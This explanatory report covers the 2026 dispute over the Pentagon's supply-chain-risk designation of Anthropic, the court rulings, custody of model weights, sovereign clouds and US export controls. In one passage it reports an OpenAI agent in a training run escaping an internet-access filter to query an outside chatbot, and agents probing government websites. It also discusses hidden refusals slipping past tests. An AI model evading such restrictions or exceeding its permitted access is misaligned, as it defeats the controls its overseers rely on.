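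On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If the company refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

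The formal designations followed in early March under two laws, which Congress wrote differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
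| Court that heard the challenge | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one on 25 September 2026 |

Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains that there were two cases because challenges under § 4713 go straight to the appeals court. Anthropic filed both on 9 March. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) says it did not receive the department's written determination until ten days later.

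The first rulings also split. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation. The court gave more weight to the military's choice of AI during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In San Francisco, the government also retreated from Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. The Justice Department accepted that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

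### Judge Lin's ruling in August

Lin found the § 3252 designation unlawful. The law concerns adversaries who sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that it did not cover a company openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand.

Lin's reasoning depended heavily on the lack of remote access. The government had justified its action with a four-page memorandum by Michael, which relied on Anthropic's supposed ability to interfere with Claude after deployment. The government gave up that claim and also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, and Lin attributed this distrust mainly to the company's statements in the press.

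She thought the government's conduct contradicted its fears. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which would make the company essential to national security. On 4 March, a day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." The government was also discussing the use of Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive settings.

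Lin did not order the department to buy Claude. It remained free to choose another supplier.

The next day, Joel Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the department in the Washington case, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That concern is reasonable, since a military needs to know that a product it depends on will work. But it could justify changing suppliers without a finding that the old one might sabotage the system.

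### The D.C. Circuit's ruling in September

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the other designation. On the main question, he held that a company that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks is "manipulating" it. He found that the word does not always imply a bad motive, and that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him. He had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were "noble".

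The majority relied first on restrictions already in the model. It reasoned that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Katsas called this manipulation a "certainty", which is more than the risk the law requires. The majority also cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests. In at least one case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

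The majority then found that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design in a way that would stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Anthropic's lack of remote access did not defeat this argument. The government had abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A developer can therefore be considered a risk because of its work before delivery, even if it gives up all control over the installed copy.

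The disagreement turns partly on how much testing can reveal. The government argued that Anthropic might secretly build in limits that the department's tests would miss. If a new version wrongly refuses a fraction q of tasks, and the department tests N tasks chosen at random, the chance of missing the fault is

(1 − q)ᴺ

If a model refuses one in 10,000 requests, 5,000 random tests have about a 61% chance of missing the refusal, and 30,000 tests have a 5% chance. A refusal that only a particular phrase sets off could go undetected through any number of random tests. So the government's fear is technically sound, but it applies to every developer of a closed model. The department could also protect itself by declining an update, though it would then be using an older model.

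The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It concluded that the department had excluded the company for refusing the contract terms, not for its speech. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because she had applied a law that applies only if there is an adversary.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that she argued the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended. Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reports that at the hearing in May she had asked whether there was any evidence that Anthropic was a bad actor and called the designation a "spectacular overreach". Some accounts misreport her position. PJ Media also attributes the majority opinion to her, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse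 summary says she argued that Anthropic did fit the law's definition, probably because of a missing "not".

The majority's definition seems to cover OpenAI as well. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests, and by its own account it has more control over them after delivery than Anthropic had. This does not mean OpenAI is likely to be excluded, because the defense secretary would first have to determine that removing its products was necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. But whether a developer's safeguards count as a threat now depends heavily on the secretary's judgement.

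### Since the September ruling

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

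A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request. They warned that developers would hesitate to adopt safeguards if any safeguard the department disliked could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

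Unless the court reverses its decision, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

### Recalling an installed model

Suppose a developer discovers that one of its models can be tricked into attacking the network it runs on. The developer can stop the model the same day on its own servers, but at a customer's site it first has to reach someone with the authority to act, and it may not know how many copies exist or where they are. The customer then decides whether the danger justifies losing the model.

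A flaw in the weights remains until the site has tested and installed a new version. Claude Gov's approval process would have applied to an urgent replacement too, unless the department waived it. In the meantime the customer could add a filter, disable some functions or return to an earlier version, though keeping one on site means guarding another set of weights.

The removal of Claude in 2026 gives some idea of how long it takes to remove a model, although the customer ordered it and the reason was not a technical flaw. Civilian agencies that only connected to Claude could cut it off quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access on 27 February, the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week.

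The Defense Department took much longer. On 5 March its chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September. On 10 September Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved. The department could have switched Claude off sooner if it had been willing to work without a replacement. Instead it kept using a product it had called an urgent security risk, and a commander might do the same after a developer's warning.

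A developer can stop its own work much more easily than a customer's, as OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to restrict its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models. Tools are programs that let a model act, for example by running code or searching a database. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

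Neither OpenAI nor the Defense Department appears to have said publicly whether the pause affected government deployments, but the effect was probably small. Press reports described it mainly as a pause in training, and the government may not have had the affected models. In September an official complained that GenAI.mil still did not let users build agents, so that platform may have had little tool use to stop. In early October Palantir's Shyam Sankar listed OpenAI's models among those in use at the department and mentioned no interruption. None of this rules out an unannounced change on a classified network.

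OpenAI might have been able to extend the pause to classified users by using its safety stack to block the model's use of tools. At Los Alamos, it would have needed the laboratory's help to do this. An air gap would have prevented the escape of 20 September, since there would have been no outside chatbot to reach. But an agent inclined to get around restrictions could still attack other machines on the same classified network.

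A reliable recall mechanism would face the same objection as an expiring key, because the developer could use it to disable a useful model during a dispute. The department called that possibility a security risk even when Anthropic could not disable the model. A workable arrangement would probably let the customer control shutdown and require the developer to send warnings. The contract could set a deadline for the customer to acknowledge a warning and specify which functions to suspend while the two sides investigate.

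### Answering for use the developer cannot see

Anthropic had forbidden two uses of Claude but could not see whether users were complying. If a military user had broken the rules, the company could have learned of it only from the government, a contractor or the press. The monitor on Claude Gov was recording risk scores, but someone on the government's side would have had to read them and tell the company what they found.

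Amodei accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions. On that view, the government answers for how it uses a model, including when it ignores the developer's advice. The developer still answers for what it knew and controlled before delivery: how it trained and tested the model, and whether it told the customer about the model's failures. If Claude misidentified a target, for example, investigators would need to know whether Anthropic had warned that Claude was unreliable at identifying targets and whether the commander had received the warning.

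A developer could misuse this division of responsibility by arranging not to know what its customer does. Cleared staff at the site make it harder for the developer to claim ignorance, but they may not be free to report what they see. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government violated the terms. It would first need evidence that its own lawyers were allowed to read, and it would have to consider that the department might respond by designating it a supply-chain risk.

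## Foreign governments, sovereign clouds and private data centres

In most known deliveries of model weights, the US government has been both the customer and the lawmaker. When a developer installs a model in another country, different states hold those two roles. The host country's government has power over the building and its staff, while the US government keeps power over the American companies that supply the model, the cloud software and the chips. Foreign customers often respond by asking for a sovereign cloud, but suppliers use that term for at least four different promises.

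### Four meanings of sovereignty

Data residency means the customer's data stays on machines inside the country. It is the easiest of the promises to keep and check, but it does not determine who can read what is on those machines.

Local operation means the administrators work in the country for a local company, but they may still have to install updates from a foreign supplier that they cannot fully examine.

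Local legal control means that foreign courts and agencies have no power over any company that can reach the data. France's SecNumCloud label for cloud providers is meant to ensure this, partly by limiting foreign ownership. Shareholders from outside the European Union may each hold no more than 24% of a provider, and no more than 39% together.

Operational independence means the system keeps working if the foreign supplier withdraws. For this, the customer needs its own usable copy of the weights, the keys to decrypt it, spare parts and staff who can repair the inference software.

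A data centre in Warsaw that an American cloud company owns and runs would provide only data residency. If a Polish company ran it but depended on the American company for monthly software licences, Poland would gain local operation but not independence from the supplier. If a ministry downloaded an open model and ran it on rented servers abroad, no supplier could take the model away, but the ministry's documents would leave the country.

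In June 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's director of public and legal affairs in France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French approval. He added that this had never happened.

### What is known about actual deployments

In September 2025, OpenAI, Microsoft and the German software company SAP announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for the country's public sector (SAP, 2025). According to Verdict, SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud will provide the service on Microsoft's Azure infrastructure to government departments, administrative bodies and research institutions. OpenAI said the launch was planned for 2026, but the companies do not appear to have confirmed that the service has opened.

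Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promised "the highest standards of sovereignty" but did not say which kind he meant. A German subsidiary could run the service locally. The announcement does not settle whether OpenAI's weights will sit in Delos's data centres or Delos will pass requests to a copy elsewhere. In either case, German agencies would depend on two American companies for new versions of the model and the platform.

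OpenAI's wider country programme includes Stargate UAE, a data centre planned for Abu Dhabi. Under the plan, announced in May 2025, the Emirati company G42 would build the data centre, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The United Arab Emirates would gain computing power on its own soil, but American companies would keep administrative control. This protects the weights better than letting G42 administer the site, but it gives the Emirates less independence.

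The table compares these two plans with two offers that do not depend on a foreign government. One is the service described earlier from Cirrascale, an American company that runs Google's Gemini in its own data centres. The other is GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

| Deployment | Host and operator | Who holds the weights | Who holds the keys | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
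| OpenAI for Germany | Delos Cloud, on Microsoft's platform | Not stated | Not stated | Planned for 2026; opening not confirmed |
| Stargate UAE | G42 builds; OpenAI and Oracle operate | Presumably the operators | Not stated | Announced in 2025; first part planned for 2026 |
| Gemini at Cirrascale | Cirrascale | Cirrascale has physical custody | Not stated | On offer |
| GLM-5.2, downloaded | Whoever downloads it | Whoever downloads it | Nobody needs one | Available |

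Only the open model has a clear answer in every column. A foreign government negotiating for a closed model should therefore ask about custody and keys directly, because the word "sovereign" in a supplier's offer does not specify either.

### When two states can give orders

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers of communication and computing services to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" in response to a valid US order, even if the data is stored abroad. Much depends on what counts as control. Microsoft might have nothing readable to produce if Delos ran the German machines and held all the keys, but a US court might decide that Microsoft had control if its engineers could log in to make repairs.

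Under European data protection law, a foreign order is not by itself a valid reason to transfer personal data unless an international agreement supports it. An American cloud company could therefore have to choose between disobeying a US court and breaking European law. The customer would bear the consequences, and a US court can sometimes forbid the company from telling the customer about the order.

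The developer's worry is that the host country's authorities can gain access to the weights. Police with a warrant can seize servers. A local court hearing a contract dispute can order the host to preserve its disks as evidence, which would stop the developer from having its model deleted. The country's intelligence services may also have secret powers over companies in its territory.

Britain is a friendly country with such powers. In early 2025 its government reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to users' encrypted backups, under a law that restricts companies from disclosing such orders. The case did not concern AI models, and it is unclear whether the same law could be used to obtain weights. But a similar order could require a host to help copy a model and hide this from the developer, even if the host was acting in good faith and whatever its contract with the developer said.

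A developer can also lose physical access. Its engineers need permission to enter the country and the building, and the host government can withdraw that permission during a dispute. If the developer owns the machines, it may have to go through that country's courts to recover them. Binding the weights to particular hardware offers less protection if the state keeps that hardware too. No foreign government appears to have seized a frontier model in this way.

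Arbitration gives the developer some protection. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, under which their courts generally enforce arbitration awards from other member countries. US law also allows lawsuits against foreign states over their commercial activities, though it limits which of their property a successful plaintiff can seize. If a government keeps a developer's weights, the developer can recover money through these routes but is much less likely to get the weights deleted.

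### The export control that never took effect in practice

US regulations briefly included specific conditions for sending closed weights abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, added them in January 2025 in what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule.

The control applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. A common estimate for a language model is

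training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

so a model that uses all of its one trillion parameters for every token would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. BIS thought at the time that no existing model met the conditions but expected some to do so soon.

The control exempted published weights and closed models trained with fewer operations than the most powerful published model, so the threshold would rise whenever someone released a larger open model. If a developer had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would have needed no licence. A closed model built on published weights was also exempt if its extra training used no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training total, whichever was higher.

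For models above the threshold, exporters needed a licence for every destination, and BIS would presume against granting one outside a short list of allies that included Germany but not the United Arab Emirates. The rule also covered weights trained abroad on certain chips subject to US export controls, so a French developer that trained a large enough closed model on NVIDIA hardware could have needed US permission to install it for a customer in Brazil.

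The rule covered security as well as destinations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, wrote that BIS would allow companies to store the most advanced US weights abroad only under stringent security conditions. Foreign sites would then have had a legal requirement designed to protect the weights themselves, which US accreditation lacks.

BIS never enforced any of this. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with some of the requirements, the Commerce Department said it was withdrawing the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Thompson Hine (2025). The department promised a replacement. The control on weights stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, so a cautious exporter could not treat it as repealed.

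The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the repeal formal on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that BIS removed the classification for model weights and the provision covering weights trained abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also lists the removal of the classification. Neither law firm mentions a replacement control on weights.

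A US developer can therefore probably send closed weights to most friendly countries without a licence specific to AI. Sanctions still apply, as do restrictions on certain military and intelligence users. A model retrained on controlled military information could also come under the rules for exporting defence technology. But when a developer installs an ordinary commercial model in an allied ministry, the security conditions now have to come from the contract.

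### The order to cut off foreign users

Even without a general control, a developer cannot count on being free to export. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could receive its Mythos or Fable models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* reports that a US company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards that could give users access to powerful hacking capabilities.

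Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the company could not check every user's nationality in that time, so it disabled the models for all customers worldwide. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5. Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved US institutions, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. In October, CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reported that the department had since lifted the order.

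The letter went further than the 2025 rule, which had covered only weights, by treating the model itself as the controlled item and use through an API as an export. BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if the user did not receive the software or the technology behind it. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that at least some lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power.

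BIS based the order on two existing powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach a foreign military intelligence service. The models' reported hacking abilities gave that risk a factual basis, but the lawyers writing for Mondaq found no precedent for using it to restrict every foreign person in every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The order's withdrawal may leave the court with nothing to decide, in which case the government could use the same argument again.

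Foreign governments also face uncertainty over new releases. In June 2026 President Trump created a voluntary federal review of frontier models by executive order. The administration has not published the framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asks whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that open-weight models from US companies are exempt. A foreign ministry that wants to know when it will get its next model may therefore find an open-weight one easier to plan around.

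### Chips as a condition of hosting

The November rule removed the control on weights but tightened controls on the hardware needed to run them. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. They don't need this licence if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier files reports. Holland & Knight lists a further licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only approved entities.

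The exemption can discourage local operation. In Malaysia, an American cloud company could receive chips under the exemption, while a Malaysian company offering a ministry the same service would need its supplier to obtain a licence. The American host would be quicker to equip, but the ministry would depend on a company that US courts can order to produce the ministry's data.

Hosts in every country must also watch who else uses their machines. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. BIS measures this in total processing performance (TPP):

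TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits per operation

An NVIDIA H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The limit of 12 million therefore equals about 760 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold low and notes that the abandoned 2025 rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

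The restriction continues after delivery and applies to operators that had no part in importing the chips. A sovereign cloud that serves only its own ministries would stay well below the limit on Chinese use, but one that rented spare capacity to Chinese companies might have to stop or seek US permission, even if the contracts were lawful locally. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has legal authority for the whole restriction, because BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export. Until a court rules, a host that depends on American chips has good reason to comply.

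### The case for a local copy

At a G7 summit in June, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned of the harm if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". The cut-off of Fable supports his concern. A hospital group or tax authority that had built its work around the model could have lost it for nearly three weeks because of a letter to a company in another country, even if the customer had broken no rule and had no dispute with its supplier.

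A local copy would probably have kept running, since the order could not delete files from a machine in Berlin. The letter was addressed to Anthropic, but US export rules can also cover transfers within a foreign country. The department could have sent a similar letter to an American company that ran the German site, and that company's engineers might then have had to stop work. A German operator with its own weights and keys would have been in a stronger position, though it could still have lost updates and technical support.

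For such customers, a key that expires unless an American developer renews it would recreate the off switch they were trying to avoid. Even if the developer were willing to renew the key, the US government might forbid it. A customer could ask a company in a third country to hold an emergency key and release it after a cut-off. This would need careful legal work in advance, because US authorities might treat the release as another transfer of the controlled model.

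Foreign governments also have legitimate secrets to protect. A foreign ministry preparing for trade talks with Washington would not want its negotiating papers on servers that a US court or intelligence agency could reach. Running the model in its own country reduces that risk, as long as the supplier has no hidden or contractual access to the prompts. Local control also lets the ministry keep a version it has tested, instead of accepting each change on the developer's schedule.

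In an October 2026 letter to California's governor, Anthropic opposed requiring developers to build kill switches for whole models and preferred narrower measures, such as disabling one AI agent or cutting off a specific customer, according to CNA. These measures would spare other users in an emergency. But they should reassure a foreign government in a dispute with Washington less than other users, because that government could be the customer cut off.

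Open weights remove most of the supplier's power to cut off the customer. The National Law Review points out that leading Chinese models are cheaper and can be downloaded, though using them can create legal risks, especially for companies subject to US export rules. It says companies that want to depend on neither the United States nor China have no third option. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada license models for customers to run themselves, so the claim can be true only of models close to the frontier.

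A copy of a weaker model may still be the better choice for some work. The National Law Review cites estimates by US government evaluators that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the American frontier in July 2026. A tax office that uses a model to summarise letters might accept that gap in return for continuity, but an agency defending networks against the newest hacking tools might not.

### Private customers compared with governments

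A bank, hospital or manufacturer that hosts a closed model usually guards it less well than a classified site would. Its administrators do not have security clearances, and the law may limit how far an employer can investigate their finances or foreign contacts. Its servers may share a building with other companies' equipment, and they often need connections to branches, suppliers and the internet.

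Private companies are easier to hold to a contract than governments. Under US trade secret law, a court can order a company to stop using a model and, in exceptional cases, have officers seize property before the company knows about the lawsuit, but when a federal agency breaks a contract, the Court of Federal Claims mainly offers money. A private customer also cannot classify the evidence and has no special immunity from an ordinary lawsuit.

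Developers can use this position to ask for terms that a defence ministry might refuse. A contract could require log audits, prompt notice of a theft, and a fixed payment for any unauthorised copy. Fixing the payment in advance helps because the loss from one leaked copy is hard to prove. The amount should be one the customer can afford, since a promise of $500 million from a company worth $50 million would not cover the loss and might not deter an employee.

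The bargaining position changes again when a private customer is valuable to its government. A foreign state that owns part of a telephone company may be able to obtain the company's data or direct its managers, even if the developer's contract with the company looks like an ordinary commercial one. Developers therefore need to know who controls the company and to require notice if that changes.

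Private customers can also go bankrupt or be bought, which rarely happens to ministries. If an administrator sells a failed company's servers without wiping them, the buyer may receive the weights. The licence would still forbid using the weights, but the developer might not know who had bought the equipment. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the decryption keys in a separate device that it owns and requiring the customer to destroy the weights before any sale.

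## Whether government deliveries weaken the practice of keeping weights in-house

Most leading American developers run the weights of their best models themselves or leave them with a large cloud company. OpenAI departed from this practice when it delivered o3 to Los Alamos. How much that matters depends on how firm the practice was and whether other customers can now expect the same treatment.

### How the practice arose

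In 2019 OpenAI delayed publishing the weights of the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse. It never published the weights of its next model, GPT-3, which customers could use only through an API from June 2020. OpenAI said that the API would earn money for research, that few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and that the company could respond to misuse more easily, but it did not give theft of the weights as a reason.

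Developers later added security reasons for keeping weights in-house. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls with its Claude Opus 4 model to protect weights that, "if compromised, could allow users to access our models without deployment protections". One control requires two people to approve access to the weights. The company's plans, published in October 2024 and still listed in Anthropic (2026), included fake weights to lure intruders and research tools that work without direct access to the real ones. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks also call for stronger protection against theft as models become more capable.

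The practice had exceptions from the start. Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020, three months after OpenAI's API opened, and has since hosted many OpenAI models in its own cloud. Amazon and Google host Claude. Some developers of closed models also publish the weights of other models. xAI released Grok-1's weights in 2024, and OpenAI published two smaller models, gpt-oss, in the same month that Los Alamos announced its deployment of o3.

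Keeping weights in-house was mostly a commercial habit that developers later defended on security grounds. It applied to each company's best closed models, and "in-house" included a few very large cloud companies. No US law required it, and a developer could make an exception for one customer without breaking a public promise. The habit still helped in negotiations, because a developer could tell any customer that it never handed over such a model for use on the customer's own machines, but OpenAI can no longer say this.

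### What safety frameworks require for a government's copy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described its security standards as protecting models "from unauthorized access, theft, or compromise by malicious actors". A copy that the company licenses to a ministry is neither stolen nor unauthorised, so this definition does not rule out a delivery. But the policy also required the company to document how a model in a partner's environment would meet the same security criteria, so a badly guarded government site would have been a problem even with a valid licence.

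The 2025 policy treated states mainly as attackers. It required protection against theft by non-state groups for models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, and planned protection against states for more capable models. Version 2.2 narrowed the first standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, according to Anthropic's version history. Commentators have disagreed about whether a cloud company's staff count as insiders. If they do, the administrators at a government site probably do too, and the standard would not have covered the most skilled of them.

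Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the 2025 protections as a minimum and separately makes recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for AI that could automate the work of top research teams. This security is designed to stop the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Parties bound by such a regime would not have to defend their weights against each other. Anthropic seems to have written this with rival developers in mind, but a government that joined such a regime could claim the same trust.

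These passages neither exempt a government's copy nor oblige the developer to refuse a delivery, so the developer has to judge whether the site is good enough. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the new framework still relies largely on self-reporting. For a classified site, the public might never learn how the developer reached its judgement.

### Other customers and rival developers

A bank or foreign ministry that wants its own copy of the weights can now cite Los Alamos as a precedent. OpenAI could reply that the laboratory has armed guards, cleared staff and a classified network. Most banks lack these, but Britain's or France's nuclear weapons establishments could offer much the same. To refuse them, OpenAI would have to say that it trusts the US government more than the British or French government, or that it wants its weights to stay under American law. Both reasons are reasonable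 for a US company but awkward to give to an ally.

Competition could lead more developers to hand over their weights, since a developer that refuses may lose the customer to one that agrees. Anthropic explains its 2026 rewrite partly with a similar argument, that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

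The timing of Google's offer suggests that OpenAI's delivery to Los Alamos is not the only thing weakening the practice of keeping weights in-house. Google announced Gemini for customers' own data centres in April 2025, a month before that delivery. It was responding to customers whose data could not leave their premises, and that demand would exist without Los Alamos. Open-weight models also weaken the practice, because a customer that insists on holding the weights can get a model from NVIDIA or a Chinese developer.

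Since then, access to closed models has spread through the US government much faster than possession of their weights. In February 2026 xAI reached an agreement to deploy on the Pentagon's classified networks, while OpenAI and Google were negotiating over military uses, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic refuses Pentagon demand to loosen military AI restrictions*. OpenAI's later agreement for classified work allows only cloud deployment. If a cloud company holds the weights under that agreement, it resembles the arrangement OpenAI has had with Microsoft for years, but with stricter rules on physical access.

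Unlike a bank, a government can also help protect a developer from foreign states in return for its weights. Gekker and colleagues argue that AI companies face threats from foreign states that no company can handle alone. The experts they consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as the most important task in AI security, and the paper also calls on governments to share classified intelligence about threats with developers. Some of its authors work for companies that would gain from its other recommendations, but these mostly ask for government action. A close relationship with the government could make all copies of a developer's weights safer, though the government could provide this help without receiving the weights.

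### Copies that age but stay on site

Models age quickly, which limits what a government gains from a single delivery. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and delivered it in May. It released GPT-5 on 7 August, three weeks before Los Alamos announced that o3 was running on its classified network. Anyone who stole a copy of o3 that autumn would have had a model from the previous generation.

But an old model can still be dangerous. Anthropic's thresholds depend on what a model can do, such as help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, so a model that passes one stays above it when a better model comes out. OpenAI judged that o3 was below the High level in its framework, where stricter safeguards begin, but as a precaution it treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High for biology and chemistry. Delivering GPT-5 or a later model would therefore have been a larger exception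 than delivering o3.

Old copies also accumulate unless someone deletes them. Suppose each of s sites receives one new version at the start of every year and keeps all the earlier ones. After y years, the sites hold s × y copies, and the total time for which they have had to guard them is

copy-years = s × y(y + 1) ÷ 2

If five sites each received a new version at the start of every year and kept the old ones, after four years they would hold 20 copies and would have guarded them for a total of 50 copy-years. If each site deleted the old version whenever a new one arrived, the totals would be five copies and 20 copy-years. Deletion would reduce the exposure, measured in copy-years, as much as cutting the number of sites from five to two. These figures are invented and ignore backups. The developer can write deletion into a contract more easily than it can refuse a powerful customer.

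### Whether possession replaces consent

A government that holds a working copy of a model could have less reason to heed the developer's objections. In February 2026, Emil Michael told technology executives that the military wanted AI models at all classification levels, and officials considered the companies' usage rules unnecessary, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*. A month earlier, Hegseth had ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. Both demands were about how the military could use the models, and neither required it to hold the weights. But freedom of use is worth more to a customer if the supplier cannot withdraw the model.

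The dispute over Claude is the best available test, with mixed results. The department could already run Claude on classified systems that Anthropic could not reach, and the company had no technical way to enforce its limits. If access to an installed model were enough, the department could have ignored Anthropic. Instead it negotiated, made threats and finally changed suppliers.

There are several possible reasons. The department's lawyers may have wanted valid terms, or AWS may have been unwilling to break its own agreement with Anthropic. The department also depended on Anthropic for newer versions. A copy on its own machines would have removed the need for AWS's cooperation, but not that dependence. The developer's consent therefore remains valuable as long as models keep improving quickly. If progress slowed, an old copy would stay useful for longer and the government would have less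 reason to compromise.

### What the Defense Production Act could compel

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private companies for national defence. Presidents have used it for purposes including pandemic supplies, baby formula and electricity, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). In February 2026 a senior defence official said that if Anthropic did not give way, Hegseth would have the act invoked, "compelling them to be used by the Pentagon" (Copp and Duncan, *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff*).

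Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the threat probably referred to Title I of the act. Title I gives the government two main powers. The government can move its orders ahead of a company's other work, which it does regularly. It can also make a company accept a contract, or allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions the president chooses. The government used this second power to ration metals during the Korean War but has barely used it since, so courts have had little chance to set its limits.

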